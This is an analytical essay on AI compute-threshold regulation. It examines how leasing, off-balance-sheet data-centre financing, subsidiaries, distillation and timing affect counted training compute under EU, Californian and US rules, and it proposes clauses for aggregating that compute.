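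The venture's debt stays off Meta's balance sheet because Meta does not consolidate the venture. US rules require a company to consolidate an entity only if it has both significant exposure to the entity and power over its main activities. Meta's possible losses are plainly significant, so the outcome depends on whether it has that power. Meta concluded that decisions about selling the buildings or finding new tenants affect the venture's results most, and that it does not have the power to make them.

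This is a defensible reading, since the venture would need another tenant if Meta left. But Meta decides whether to stay, and an accountant who gave that more weight might have consolidated the venture. Ernst & Young, Meta's auditor, accepted Meta's conclusion but marked it a "critical audit matter", a label for judgements that an auditor found especially difficult. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as a rare warning.

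The accounting test reveals very little about computing because it depends on who would sell the buildings or find the next tenant. An AI regulator wants to know who is using them now. A compute rule that borrowed the accounting definition of control could treat Hyperion as somebody else's data centre while Meta occupied all of it.

### Estimates of shadow borrowing

Hyperion is one of many such deals. In March 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published a short analysis of them, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. It uses the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work much like debt but mostly stay off companies' balance sheets. In the usual arrangement, a separate vehicle builds or buys a data centre with borrowed money. The technology company takes a minority stake, signs long leases or promises to buy computing capacity,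 and often gives guarantees. The company's payments service the vehicle's debt.

Meta made a similar deal in July 2026 with the investment firm BlackRock, for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta described the same 80/20 ownership split and four-year leases, with $12.5 billion of debt and a guarantee that starts at about $13 billion.

BIS did not estimate total shadow borrowing. The newspaper Nikkei estimated in July 2026 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of debt off their balance sheets, about eight times as much as four years earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, compares this with the $1.35 trillion of debt the five companies report.

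Estimates like this depend heavily on what the analyst includes, and two honest estimates based on Meta's own figures can differ widely. The September figures come from a report on Meta's latest filing, *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (金融界, 2026). The purchase commitments also appear in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

| Meta's obligations ($ billion) | End of March 2026 | End of September 2026 |
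|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt on the balance sheet | 58.8 | 80.9 |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | 182.9 | 355.7 |
| Purchases that Meta cannot cancel | 237.7 | 454.5 |
| Further cloud capacity it may have to buy | 14.7 | 14.7 |

Meta's off-balance-sheet total in September was $356 billion counting only the leases, or $825 billion counting everything below the first row. Larry McDonald, a Wall Street strategist, had earlier put Meta's off-balance-sheet financing at about $600 billion.

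The purchases could arguably be left out, because they include electricity, virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses that suppliers have yet to deliver, and few people would call an undelivered order a debt. But they also include a great deal of cloud computing capacity, and contracts for it can commit a company for years, much as a lease does.

Renewals make another large difference to total rent. Hyperion's rent is $12.3 billion if Meta leaves after four years, but about $62 billion if it stays for 20 at the same rate. An analyst must also decide whether to discount future payments, as accountants do for leases on the balance sheet.

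Adding Meta's rent to the Hyperion bonds counts the same money twice, because the rent will help to repay the bonds. Any estimate also goes out of date quickly, because Meta's leases and firm purchases together almost doubled between March and September.

Stanciuc describes the $1.65 trillion as money tied up in special-purpose vehicles like Enron's, but such vehicles are only a small part of Meta's total. In March, Meta's maximum exposure to Hyperion was $46 billion, while the leases and purchases in the table came to more than $420 billion.

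### Lawful and mostly disclosed

Nobody in this debate has shown that the arrangements break accounting rules. Stanciuc calls them "perfectly legal" and attributes this to the tighter rules and fuller disclosure that followed Enron. Gil Luria, an analyst she quotes, says the difference is that "Enron's crime was hiding them."

Meta's managers make a similar argument. When an analyst asked about the off-balance-sheet obligations in July 2026, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said that the ventures let the company reconsider its computing needs every four years and that the guarantees shrink over time (Meta, 2026). She also referred the analyst to the company's filings.

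Critics reply that a company can follow the rules and still leave investors poorly informed. In its 2026 annual report, the BIS warned about a wider set of deals in which technology companies invest in AI laboratories that then buy computing from them, and contractors build data centres and lease them back. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the BIS's complaint that the terms of these deals are "typically poorly disclosed". The BIS also saw a risk that several lenders might hold the same asset as security.

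Luria's point is stronger for Hyperion. An analyst who thinks the venture's debt is really Meta's can add back the figures from the notes, which nobody outside Lehman could do with Repo 105. The notes do not show how likely Meta is to pay under the guarantee, and they cover only Meta's side of the deal. Privately owned laboratories and contractors publish far less, so the BIS complaint fits them better.

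### Why the model's total stays the same

Under the Hyperion deal, other entities own the buildings and carry the debt that pays for them, but Meta will still decide what to train there once the campus opens. The chips will perform the same number of operations as they would in a building Meta owned.

The chips may stay on Meta's balance sheet. At the end of March 2026, Meta held servers and network equipment that had cost it $106 billion. If it installs its own machines at Hyperion, it will own the chips and rent the building.

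A cloud contract goes further, because the provider owns the chips as well. Suppose a developer trains a model on 120,000 H100 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. The table compares a developer that owns all of the chips with one that rents 100,000 of them:

| Total | Owns all the chips | Rents 100,000 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the model (operations) | 2.5×10^26 | 2.5×10^26 |
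| Peak capacity the developer uses (operations per second) | 1.2×10^20 | 1.2×10^20 |
| Peak capacity the developer owns (operations per second) | 1.2×10^20 | 2×10^19 |

Renting changes only the last row, where the developer appears to have a sixth of the capacity it uses. The rest is counted in the provider's total, much as Hyperion's debt appears in the accounts of the entity that borrowed the money. A rule that counts the operations used to train a model produces the same total in both columns. If anything, renting creates evidence, since the provider has its own records of the chip-hours.

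Financial commitments are a poor substitute for that count. Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of additional cloud capacity, but this obligation shrinks if the provider can sell the capacity to other customers. Some of the computing that Meta has promised to pay for could therefore train another company's model.

Developers could use leasing to avoid a threshold set in dollars more easily than one set in operations. BIS points out that these deals replace a large upfront investment with yearly expenses. Suppose a law covered developers that spend more than $1 billion on computing in a year. A developer that bought $1.5 billion of chips would be covered in the year of purchase, but one that leased the same chips for $350 million a year might never be, although it could train the same model. Leasing would not avoid this threshold at Hyperion, where the average rent is about $3 billion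 a year.

Financing a data centre off the balance sheet is therefore no evidence that a company intends to avoid AI rules, since it doesn't change the model's training compute. Companies also have ordinary reasons to do it. AI spending has outgrown what some of them earn, investors watch their reported debt, and nobody knows how much computing companies will need in ten years.

Lehman paid more for Repo 105 than for an ordinary repo that raised the same cash, which was good evidence of its purpose. Hyperion's debt also pays quite a high interest rate, 2.25 percentage points above US government bonds, and is rated slightly below Meta, according to an investor's note on invest24. Meta may well be paying extra for the arrangement, but it gets the right to leave after four years, which a company that borrowed and built for itself would not have. Even if the main attraction is lower reported debt,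 that matters to investors but has no bearing on a compute threshold.

### Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110

US rules have at times set compute thresholds for hardware as well as for models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, had one of each, as Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick. The model threshold was 10^26 operations for training. The hardware threshold applied to a computing cluster in a single data centre, with connections of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100 chips.

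The cluster threshold measured the machines' computing capacity, whether or not anyone was training a model on them, so leasing could not change a site's capacity. Leasing could still affect how much compute a particular developer appeared to have, depending on who had to file the report. If only the owner files, 120,000 rented chips appear under the owner's name, and the developer using them appears to have none. If the developer files too, its use of the chips becomes visible, but officials who add up the reports will count the cluster twice unless each report identifies the site.

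A shared data centre can be over the limit even if no tenant is, for example when three tenants use 40,000 chips each. Officials would learn from the report where a large cluster is, which would help them decide what to inspect, but not whether anyone there had trained a model above 10^26 operations.

The order also mixed the two measures. It defined a class of models that might help with cyberattacks. According to Harned, a model belonged to this class only if its 10^26 operations ran in a single data centre of the specified size. The definition could therefore cover one model and exclude another with equal training compute because of where the machines were. SB 1047, a California bill that predated SB 53, used the same figures for a cluster but did not require it to be in a single data centre.

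Such a rule would have been hard to apply to Hyperion. The venture owns the data centre, Meta may own the chips, and Meta will run the workloads. A rule about clusters has to specify whether a company is responsible because it owns the data centre, owns the chips or runs the workloads.

### Chips that a company can rent but not import

Leasing made a large difference to what US export controls covered. For several years the United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but its rules did not stop a company in Singapore or Malaysia from buying those chips and selling customers in China access to them over the internet.

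Chinese developers used that freedom. According to TechSpot's summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, Alibaba and ByteDance moved some training of their latest models to data centres in Southeast Asia. The shift sped up after April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The developers usually signed long leases with non-Chinese operators, who kept legal control of the hardware. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did most of its training in China because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans.

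Unlike Meta at Hyperion, these companies rented chips because of a rule. This was lawful because the export rules controlled where chips went, and these chips never went to China.

A rule about models would have treated the same work differently. Suppose a Chinese developer uses 7×10^25 operations on rented chips in Malaysia and 4×10^25 on its own chips at home. An official who estimated its training from the chips in China would find only the 4×10^25. A threshold for the model's cumulative training compute would count 1.1×10^26, because the country and the owner of the chips do not enter into it. (Whether California or the EU could enforce its law against that developer is another matter, and depends partly on where it offers the model.)

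The US government has tried several times to extend export controls to rented chips. According to TechSpot, the diffusion rule would have made it a violation to lease restricted computing abroad to Chinese customers. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025 before its full restrictions took effect.

Congress then took up the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that officials could control a foreign person's access to US-controlled items through a network connection. The 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee.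 Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* still showed no later action in June.

The Commerce Department has meanwhile acted without a new statute, through an interim rule on rented chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. As of December 2026, the kind of leasing that Alibaba and ByteDance relied on in 2025 needs a US licence if the amount is significant, even though the chips never enter China. The rule still applies to the hardware, because the licence is for using chips in a particular data centre, but whether the data centre needs one now depends on who its customers are.

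## Whether subsidiaries, contractors and timing can divide one model's total

Leasing chips doesn't change a model's training compute, but dividing the training between companies can change the total counted under the EU guidelines, because they treat further training by the original developer differently from further training by anyone else. Dates can matter too, but because compute is counted as a running total, there is much less room to exploit timing than Lehman had with its quarter-end balance sheets.

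### Who the provider is

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether they charge for it or where they are based.

The words "has one developed" cover models built by contractors. If company A hires company B to build a model and A releases it, A is the provider, even if B ran every stage of the training. A website that only hosts the model for download is not the provider. If several organisations build a model for a consortium that puts it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides such cases one by one.

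Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business. Supplying it to a single company that builds it into a product is enough. If the developer supplies the model only outside the EU and a customer brings it in as part of a product, the developer is still the provider, unless it had clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the customer becomes the provider. A model sold through another company therefore still has someone responsible for it.

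### When later training belongs to the same model

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, as does anything another company does "on behalf of the provider". The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to tell one model from the next. A provider therefore cannot restart the compute count by renaming each stage. Even if the stages counted as separate models, the compute used to produce any reused weights would carry over.

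A different rule applies to a downstream modifier, a company that is separate from the provider and does not act for it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who must comply after such a company changes a model. The Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines make explicit that this test applies only to downstream companies, not the original provider.

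The test is a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. It is also meant to spare small businesses. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European companies only modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test in 2025 but more to do so later.

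A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

### One model and two companies

Suppose A trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and B continues the training with another 2.5×10^24. All of this computation directly updates the model's parameters. The table applies the guidelines to this case and to two variations:

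| Relationship between A and B | B's share of A's compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B works for A | Irrelevant | One model with 1.15×10^25 FLOP, and A must notify |
| B is independent | 28% | The indicative test does not make B a provider |
| B is independent but adds 3.5×10^24 | 39% | B becomes a provider, and its model's total is 1.25×10^25 because it reuses A's weights |
| B is independent and can neither find out nor estimate A's compute | Unknown | A much lower limit applies, and B becomes a provider |

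The first two rows describe the same operations and the same finished model. In the first, A must notify the Commission. In the second, A's own model is below 10^25 FLOP and B is probably not a provider, so it is unclear whether anyone must notify, even though the finished model took 1.15×10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still treat B as a provider if B's work greatly changed what the model can do, since the one-third figure is only an indication.

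This gap is narrow. A's model must be below 10^25 FLOP, the combined total must be above it, and B can add at most a third of what A used. A must therefore have used more than 7.5×10^24 FLOP, and the combined total cannot exceed about 1.33×10^25 FLOP. A model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, about 5×10^26 FLOP, is far above that range. However, the guidelines do not specify how to treat a series of modifications by different independent companies, each below the one-third limit.

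The last row shows that secrecy can make the test stricter. If B cannot be expected to know A's compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces the limit with a third of a legal threshold. For an original model without systemic risk, that is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. B's 2.5×10^24 FLOP is 75 times that limit, so B would have the ordinary duties of a provider. Without A's figure, however, B could not tell whether the combined total was above 10^25 FLOP.

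### Who controls the weights

The result depends on whether B acts for A, so the evidence about their relationship matters more than the arithmetic. The European Commission says that control of the model's weights may be an important factor. Its example is fine-tuning through an API, an online interface to A's model. B supplies the training data and may pay for the work, but the weights stay on A's machines throughout, so A may count as having modified the model.

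If that is right, it raises a problem the guidelines do not address. A might fine-tune separate copies of its model for a thousand customers. No single copy would contain all of that training, so the combined total would not describe any actual model. Counting the compute behind each copy separately would make more sense.

CADE reports that a more recent AI Office document also links a modifier's duties to how much the modifier changed the model and how much operational control it has over the result.

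Control of the weights is better evidence of B's independence than a contract clause declaring it. But possession can be temporary, as it was in Repo 105, when the outside bank held the bonds for a week and Lehman was bound to buy them back. If B must hand the improved weights to A after training them on its own machines, its three months of possession should count for little.

### Groups of companies

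The guidelines contain no rule on corporate groups. They set no ownership percentage and do not mention subsidiaries or affiliates. The consortium example is the closest they come to addressing the issue. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so whether its work counts towards its parent's model depends on whether it acted on the parent's behalf.

It will often be obvious that a subsidiary is working for its parent, for example when it fine-tunes the parent's model for the parent's chatbot. A harder case is a sister company that takes the weights under a licence, trains them further and sells the result to its own customers under its own brand. It could argue that it acts for itself, although one parent controls both companies. If the regulator looked only at formalities, such as separate contracts and bank accounts, it would repeat the reasoning of Yamaichi's auditor.

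The "on behalf of" test covers an outside contractor in which the provider owns no shares, which an ownership test would miss, but it may miss the sister company, which an ownership test would cover. A functional test like "on behalf of" also sets no ownership percentage for companies to stay below, but it requires the Commission to find out who ordered the work and who benefits from it.

### Fine-tuning and reused models

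Some gaps do not depend on who did the training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined techniques that produce a more capable model with less counted compute. They wrote when Executive Order 14110 was still in force and before the EU guidelines appeared, and the guidelines have since dealt with some of their concerns:

| Technique | Remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose | Position under the EU guidelines |
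|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | The provider's own fine-tuning always counts |
| Learning from an existing model, as in distillation | Cover the new model if its teacher was over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | The teacher's own training does not count |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth | The small model's training counts, but the threshold stays the same |

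One worry about fine-tuning was that a developer could take a model below the threshold and train it further instead of training a larger one from scratch. The executive order did not specify whether to add the two amounts together. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, apparently counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already over the threshold. A model with 9×10^25 operations of initial training and 4×10^25 of fine-tuning might therefore have escaped the bill, despite a total of 1.3×10^26. SB 53 now adds the developer's later training to the total.

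Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it is so common and usually so small. The website Hugging Face, where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that would reliably improve a model. A model's prediction error varies by about 1% by chance, so they required a fall of 2%. Under the scaling law they used, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the necessary increase is:

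0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. In the two-company example, B's 28% would count under this rule. The rule would also apply to several rounds of fine-tuning taken together, which answers the guidelines' open question about a series of modifications.

But the 15% rule creates its own gap. If A itself added 1.2×10^24 FLOP to its model of 9×10^24, the total would be 1.02×10^25. The European rule counts all of it, but the 15% rule would exclude the addition because it is only 13% of the original compute. In addition, the scaling law describes pre-training, whereas fine-tuning uses data chosen to improve particular abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

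### How much compute reuse saves

Pistillo and Villalobos group two reinforcement learning techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, with distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. In kickstarting, a trained system gives demonstrations to a new one learning the same task. In reincarnation, developers use earlier systems to train a new one faster than they could from scratch.

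The reported savings vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models performed as well as ordinary ones with 60% less compute. A kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in nearly ten times fewer steps. Reincarnation took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier system, but only two to five times less to surpass it.

From this they derive a compute saving of up to tenfold, and they propose lowering the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP for models trained in these ways. A single factor is hard to defend on this evidence. A saving of 60% would justify a threshold of 4×10^24 FLOP, and they acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure savings.

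Their other remedy, which needs no estimate of the saving, is for the law to cover any student model whose teacher was over the threshold. But this would include small student models with modest abilities, and a developer who trains a student on another company's model may not know how much compute that model took. Such a rule would be acceptable for a simple duty to register, but it is harder to justify for the full European duties.

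Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version, which takes 20% to 76% less compute than starting from scratch. The guidelines partly prevent developers from using this method to divide a model's total, because they count the compute used to train reused weights. If a developer trains a small model with 4×10^24 FLOP and then uses 7×10^24 FLOP to train the expanded version, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

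### Teachers that are never released

Pistillo and Villalobos describe distillation from an "incognito" teacher, a model that is over the threshold but that the developer never puts on the market. Suppose training the teacher takes 3×10^26 FLOP, using it to generate private training data takes another 5×10^23, and training the student takes 6×10^24. The student's European total is 6.5×10^24, below the threshold, because it includes the data generation but not the teacher's training.

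Whether the developer has the heavier duties then depends on how the law treats the teacher. The EU applies these duties to models placed on its market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission does count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An official could argue that the teacher was essential for producing the student, and the developer could answer that it had stopped using the teacher before anyone bought the product. The Commission's guidelines do not settle this, though the Commission could still designate the student as having systemic risk.

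Under California's SB 53, the same developer would be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, so it would have to report critical safety incidents even if it released only the student. But releasing the student would not require a transparency report, because the student would not be a frontier model.

The gap partly reopens if separate companies train the two models. SB 53 does not add up affiliates' training, so a subsidiary that trained only the student might not be a frontier developer, even though the sister company that trained the teacher would be. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that whether an incognito teacher succeeds depends on how thoroughly regulators verify reports and whether they look for models the developer uses only internally.

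### What a pause before the reporting date changes

A developer can delay adding to a running total but, unlike Lehman with its debt, cannot reduce it before a reporting date. Suppose a training run performs 10^23 FLOP a day, which takes about 3,000 H100 chips, and starts on 1 January. It needs 120 days of computing. The table shows the effect of stopping for the last ten days of March:

| | Total on 31 March | Total on 30 June |
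|---|---|---|
| No pause | 9×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 |
| Ten-day pause | 8×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 |

The pause makes the March figure smaller and the run ten days longer, but the model's final total is the same.

A badly written rule could lose this advantage. If a law compared each quarter's computation with 10^25 FLOP separately, the uninterrupted run would count as 9×10^24 in the first quarter and 3×10^24 in the second, so it would never cross the threshold. None of the laws in Europe, California, New York or South Korea counts training compute this way.

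It is less clear when the count ends than when it starts. The Act's preamble describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment", while the European Commission tells providers to keep counting for as long as the model exists. If a provider releases a model at 9×10^24 FLOP and later adds 2×10^24, the Commission would count 1.1×10^25. The provider could cite the preamble to argue that the later training doesn't count. The Commission could reasonably answer that all of this training took place before the provider released the updated version.

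### Tests that do depend on dates

Timing has its clearest effect on tests based on annual revenue. California's test for large developers uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $1.5 billion in 2027 would become a large developer only in January 2028, even if it trained its most powerful model early in 2027. Recording a big sale in January instead of December could also delay that status by a year. Such delays affect only the extra duties of large developers.

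If compute providers had to report each large contract, a customer could avoid being reported by splitting its computing into shorter contracts. Suppose the limit were 10^26 operations per contract. A one-year contract for 1.2×10^26 would be reportable, but two consecutive six-month contracts for 6×10^25 each would not. Egan and Heim proposed a running total per customer, which avoids this problem. The US rule on reporting cash payments avoids a similar problem by adding up related payments over 12 months.

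The EU also gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this later deadline throughout these models' lives and takes a broad view of what counts as a single model. A model released in June 2025 that its provider trained much further in 2026 would therefore appear to keep the later deadline, but a model from a new pre-training run would not.

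### Forecasts, notices and the margin of error

The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can begin long before a model crosses the threshold. The Commission says a provider may have to notify it before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to reach the threshold.

Suppose the developer in the last example first plans an 80-day run with a forecast of 8×10^24 FLOP, so no notice is due. On 1 March it decides to extend the run to 120 days, which raises the forecast to 1.2×10^25. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, when the running total is about 7.3×10^24, even though the model will not cross 10^25 until 10 April.

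The date of the decision therefore matters, and the evidence for it is inside the company. Chip reservations, budgets and training plans could show that the developer expected a longer run from the start. Without them, it would be hard to tell a real change of plan from a forecast that was always too low. A low forecast can delay the notice, but the developer must still give one.

Forecasts are also imprecise. With the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, an estimate of 9×10^24 FLOP means the true total could be anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25, the true total could be on either side of the European threshold.

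In the example with two companies, an error of this size in A's figure could change who is responsible. If A had used 7×10^24 FLOP, B's 2.5×10^24 would be 36% of A's compute, so B would become a provider, though of a model trained with only 9.5×10^24 FLOP in total. If A had used 1.1×10^25, its model would have been over the threshold before B added any compute.

A provider cannot use the 30% margin to lower its best estimate, so one that calculates 1.05×10^25 FLOP has to notify. After training, the provider knows how many chip-hours it used and has much less reason to be off by 30%, but the guidelines still allow the same margin as for a forecast.

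## Aggregation rules for training compute

An aggregation rule specifies which amounts of compute a company must add together, whose they are and over what period. The European and Californian rules already count training on leased chips. Most of the work they miss is done by other companies, such as a sister company that trains the model for its own customers, or an affiliate whose computing California does not add to the developer's. The eight draft clauses below would close most of these gaps. Existing laws contain parts of several clauses, but the full set is only a proposal, and each clause has drawbacks.

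### One model and three sources of compute

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and two companies in one group train a single model. The parent uses 6×10^25 operations on its own chips and 5×10^25 on chips that it leases from a compute provider. A subsidiary then does the reinforcement learning, another 4×10^25, on chips that it owns. The model took 1.5×10^26 operations, but the reported figures depend on how the law counts:

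| Method of counting | Figures reported (operations) | Is any figure above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| By legal entity | Parent 1.1×10^26, subsidiary 4×10^25 | Yes, but it leaves out the subsidiary's work |
| By compute provider | Provider 5×10^25 | No |
| By owned hardware, each company separately | Parent 6×10^25, subsidiary 4×10^25, provider 5×10^25 | No |
| By owned hardware, parent and subsidiary together | 1.0×10^26 | No, it is exactly at the threshold |
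| By model, with affiliates | 1.5×10^26 | Yes |

When compute is counted by legal entity, the parent exceeds the threshold here only because of how this group divided the work. If the subsidiary had also done 2×10^25 of the leased training, the parent would have reported 9×10^25 and the subsidiary 6×10^25, both below the threshold. Counting by model gives 1.5×10^26 either way, which would stay above the threshold even with a 30% error.

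### Counting by model, whoever owns the chips

The first clause defines the total:

A model's cumulative training compute includes all computation used to develop it and to train any earlier weights it reuses, with shared work counted only once.

Counting the compute used to train reused weights stops a developer from restarting the count by giving each stage a new name. The European Commission's guidelines already do this, but they don't explain how to count when two sets of reused weights come from the same earlier model. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model that took 8×10^25 operations to train, trains each with another 5×10^24 and averages their weights. The resulting model took 9×10^25 operations. Adding the two copies' totals would give 1.7×10^26, because it counts the original training twice.

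Developers would have to record which earlier models each model was built from. This is easy if they trained those earlier models themselves. The main objection is that a tiny change to a very large model produces another model above the threshold, so the rules need a separate test for whether independent companies have any duties.

The second clause deals with leases:

> Computation counts toward the model it trains, whoever owns the chips or pays for them. Whoever directs the training must report it.

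Directing the training means choosing the model and its data and deciding when to stop. In the example, the parent directs the training on the leased chips and reports all the compute used. A developer already has the chip-hours in its invoices and logs, so complying with this clause takes little extra work.

Assigning training compute to a company is harder when a compute provider's engineers run the training as a service. The best evidence is which company decides what the model should learn and who may use the finished weights. If two companies share those decisions, both should be responsible for the compute figure, and one of them can file it.

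### Affiliates, contractors and control

California's statute already has most of the words it needs to cover affiliates. Repeating the revenue test's phrase "together with its affiliates" in the compute test would add the subsidiary's 4×10^25 in the example. A fuller clause would also cover contractors and partners:

> The developer must add the compute used on the model by its affiliates and by anyone who develops the model for it or jointly with it.

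The clause needs both halves because an ownership test alone misses an outside contractor, and the European "on behalf of" test alone may miss a sister company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) similarly defines a developer so that it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. The definition covers companies that agree by contract to pass a model between them as a series of public releases, but it would not cover them if they had only an informal understanding.

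Such a rule adds only the work that affiliates do on the developer's model, so it would not cover whole conglomerates, as businesses could object. If a sister company uses 9×10^25 operations to train its own weather model, the developer's total stays the same. However, companies in a group must tell each other what they have computed, which can be awkward in a joint venture whose owners compete.

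The clause also depends on what counts as control:

A company controls another if it directly or indirectly owns at least half of it. It also controls another company if it can direct that company's decisions about training and takes a significant share of the gains or losses.

The first sentence is easy to apply, and the second covers arrangements like Chewco, where Enron's exposure came from a guarantee. If the parent in the example sold 55% of its subsidiary to an investor but still guaranteed the subsidiary's debts and chose what it trained, the subsidiary's 4×10^25 FLOP would stay in the total.

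The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on advanced AI, describes an affiliate as an entity that controls or is controlled by another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. California's definition avoids this gap with the words "directly or indirectly".

A test based on decisions and risk is less predictable than a percentage. Cloud companies with large stakes in AI laboratories would worry that the test makes them affiliates. Requiring both power over decisions and a share of the financial results limits this problem. For example, a bank that lends to a laboratory would not be an affiliate, because it may lose its money but does not choose what the laboratory trains. Companies that are still unsure could ask the regulator for an advance ruling.

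New York's regulator will have some ownership data. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, and those that are privately or closely held must include information about their owners, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

### A sum that a sale does not reset

The fifth clause protects the running total:

> The training compute total keeps accumulating for as long as anyone develops the model. A sale, a new owner, a new contract or a new reporting year does not reset it.

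If the parent in the example sold its model to an unconnected buyer after 1.1×10^26 operations, any further training by the buyer would be added to that total. The seller would have to hand over its compute record with the weights, and both would have to keep the record for years. A buyer without the record could estimate the total from the number of parameters and training tokens.

The objection is that routine updates would eventually take almost any model over the threshold. A model that starts at 6×10^25 and gains 2×10^24 a month reaches 10^26 after 20 months, by which time it may be well behind the leading models. The European procedure would deal with such cases, because it lets a provider argue that a model over the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk.

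Spending limits need a different period from compute limits. The U.S. House of Representatives bill adds up the AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and repeats the calculation every month. The total includes spending whether the company records it as an expense or as an asset. The limits for "large" developers are $1 billion of spending and $50 million of revenue. A developer that leases chips for $350 million a year stays below $1 billion in any one year but spends $1.05 billion over three. The same window would be wrong for a model's compute, because early training would drop out of the total after three years even though the model still depends on it.

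### What to count without discouraging safety work

The clauses so far specify whose computation to add, but not which activities count. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles that mainly address this second question. Under these principles, a developer should count everything it spends on a project, except open resources it gets free from others and work done only to reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates but must itemise them in a report that others can audit. The law should have separate thresholds for cost and compute, and officials should regularly update the thresholds and the counting standards.

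These principles differ from the European guidelines in both directions:

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning done only to make a model refuse criminal requests | Leave out | Count |
| Testing for national security risks | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Count | Leave out |
| Versions that the developer trains and then discards | Count | Leave out if they only taught the researchers something |
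| Repeating calculations to save memory | Count | Leave out |
| Another company's free, open weights | Leave out | Count |
| The developer's own open weights | Count if released within about six months before the project | Count |

The exemption for safety work matters most near a threshold. Suppose a developer has used 9.8×10^25 operations to train a model and is considering using another 4×10^24 to train it to refuse criminal requests. Under a rule like the European one, but with a 10^26 threshold, the extra training would raise the total to 1.02×10^26 and trigger new duties, which would give the developer a reason to skip it. Under the principles, the extra training would not count, so the total would stay at 9.8×10^25.

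The weakness of the exemption is that safety training and ordinary training often happen together, so a developer could label ordinary training as safety training. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check. A cap would also help, because if developers could exempt at most 5% of a model's total compute, relabelling could hide at most about 5×10^24 operations near the threshold.

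The principles close a gap in the guidelines on distillation. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. But counting all of a teacher model's training compute would put every student of a large model over the threshold, however small the student was.

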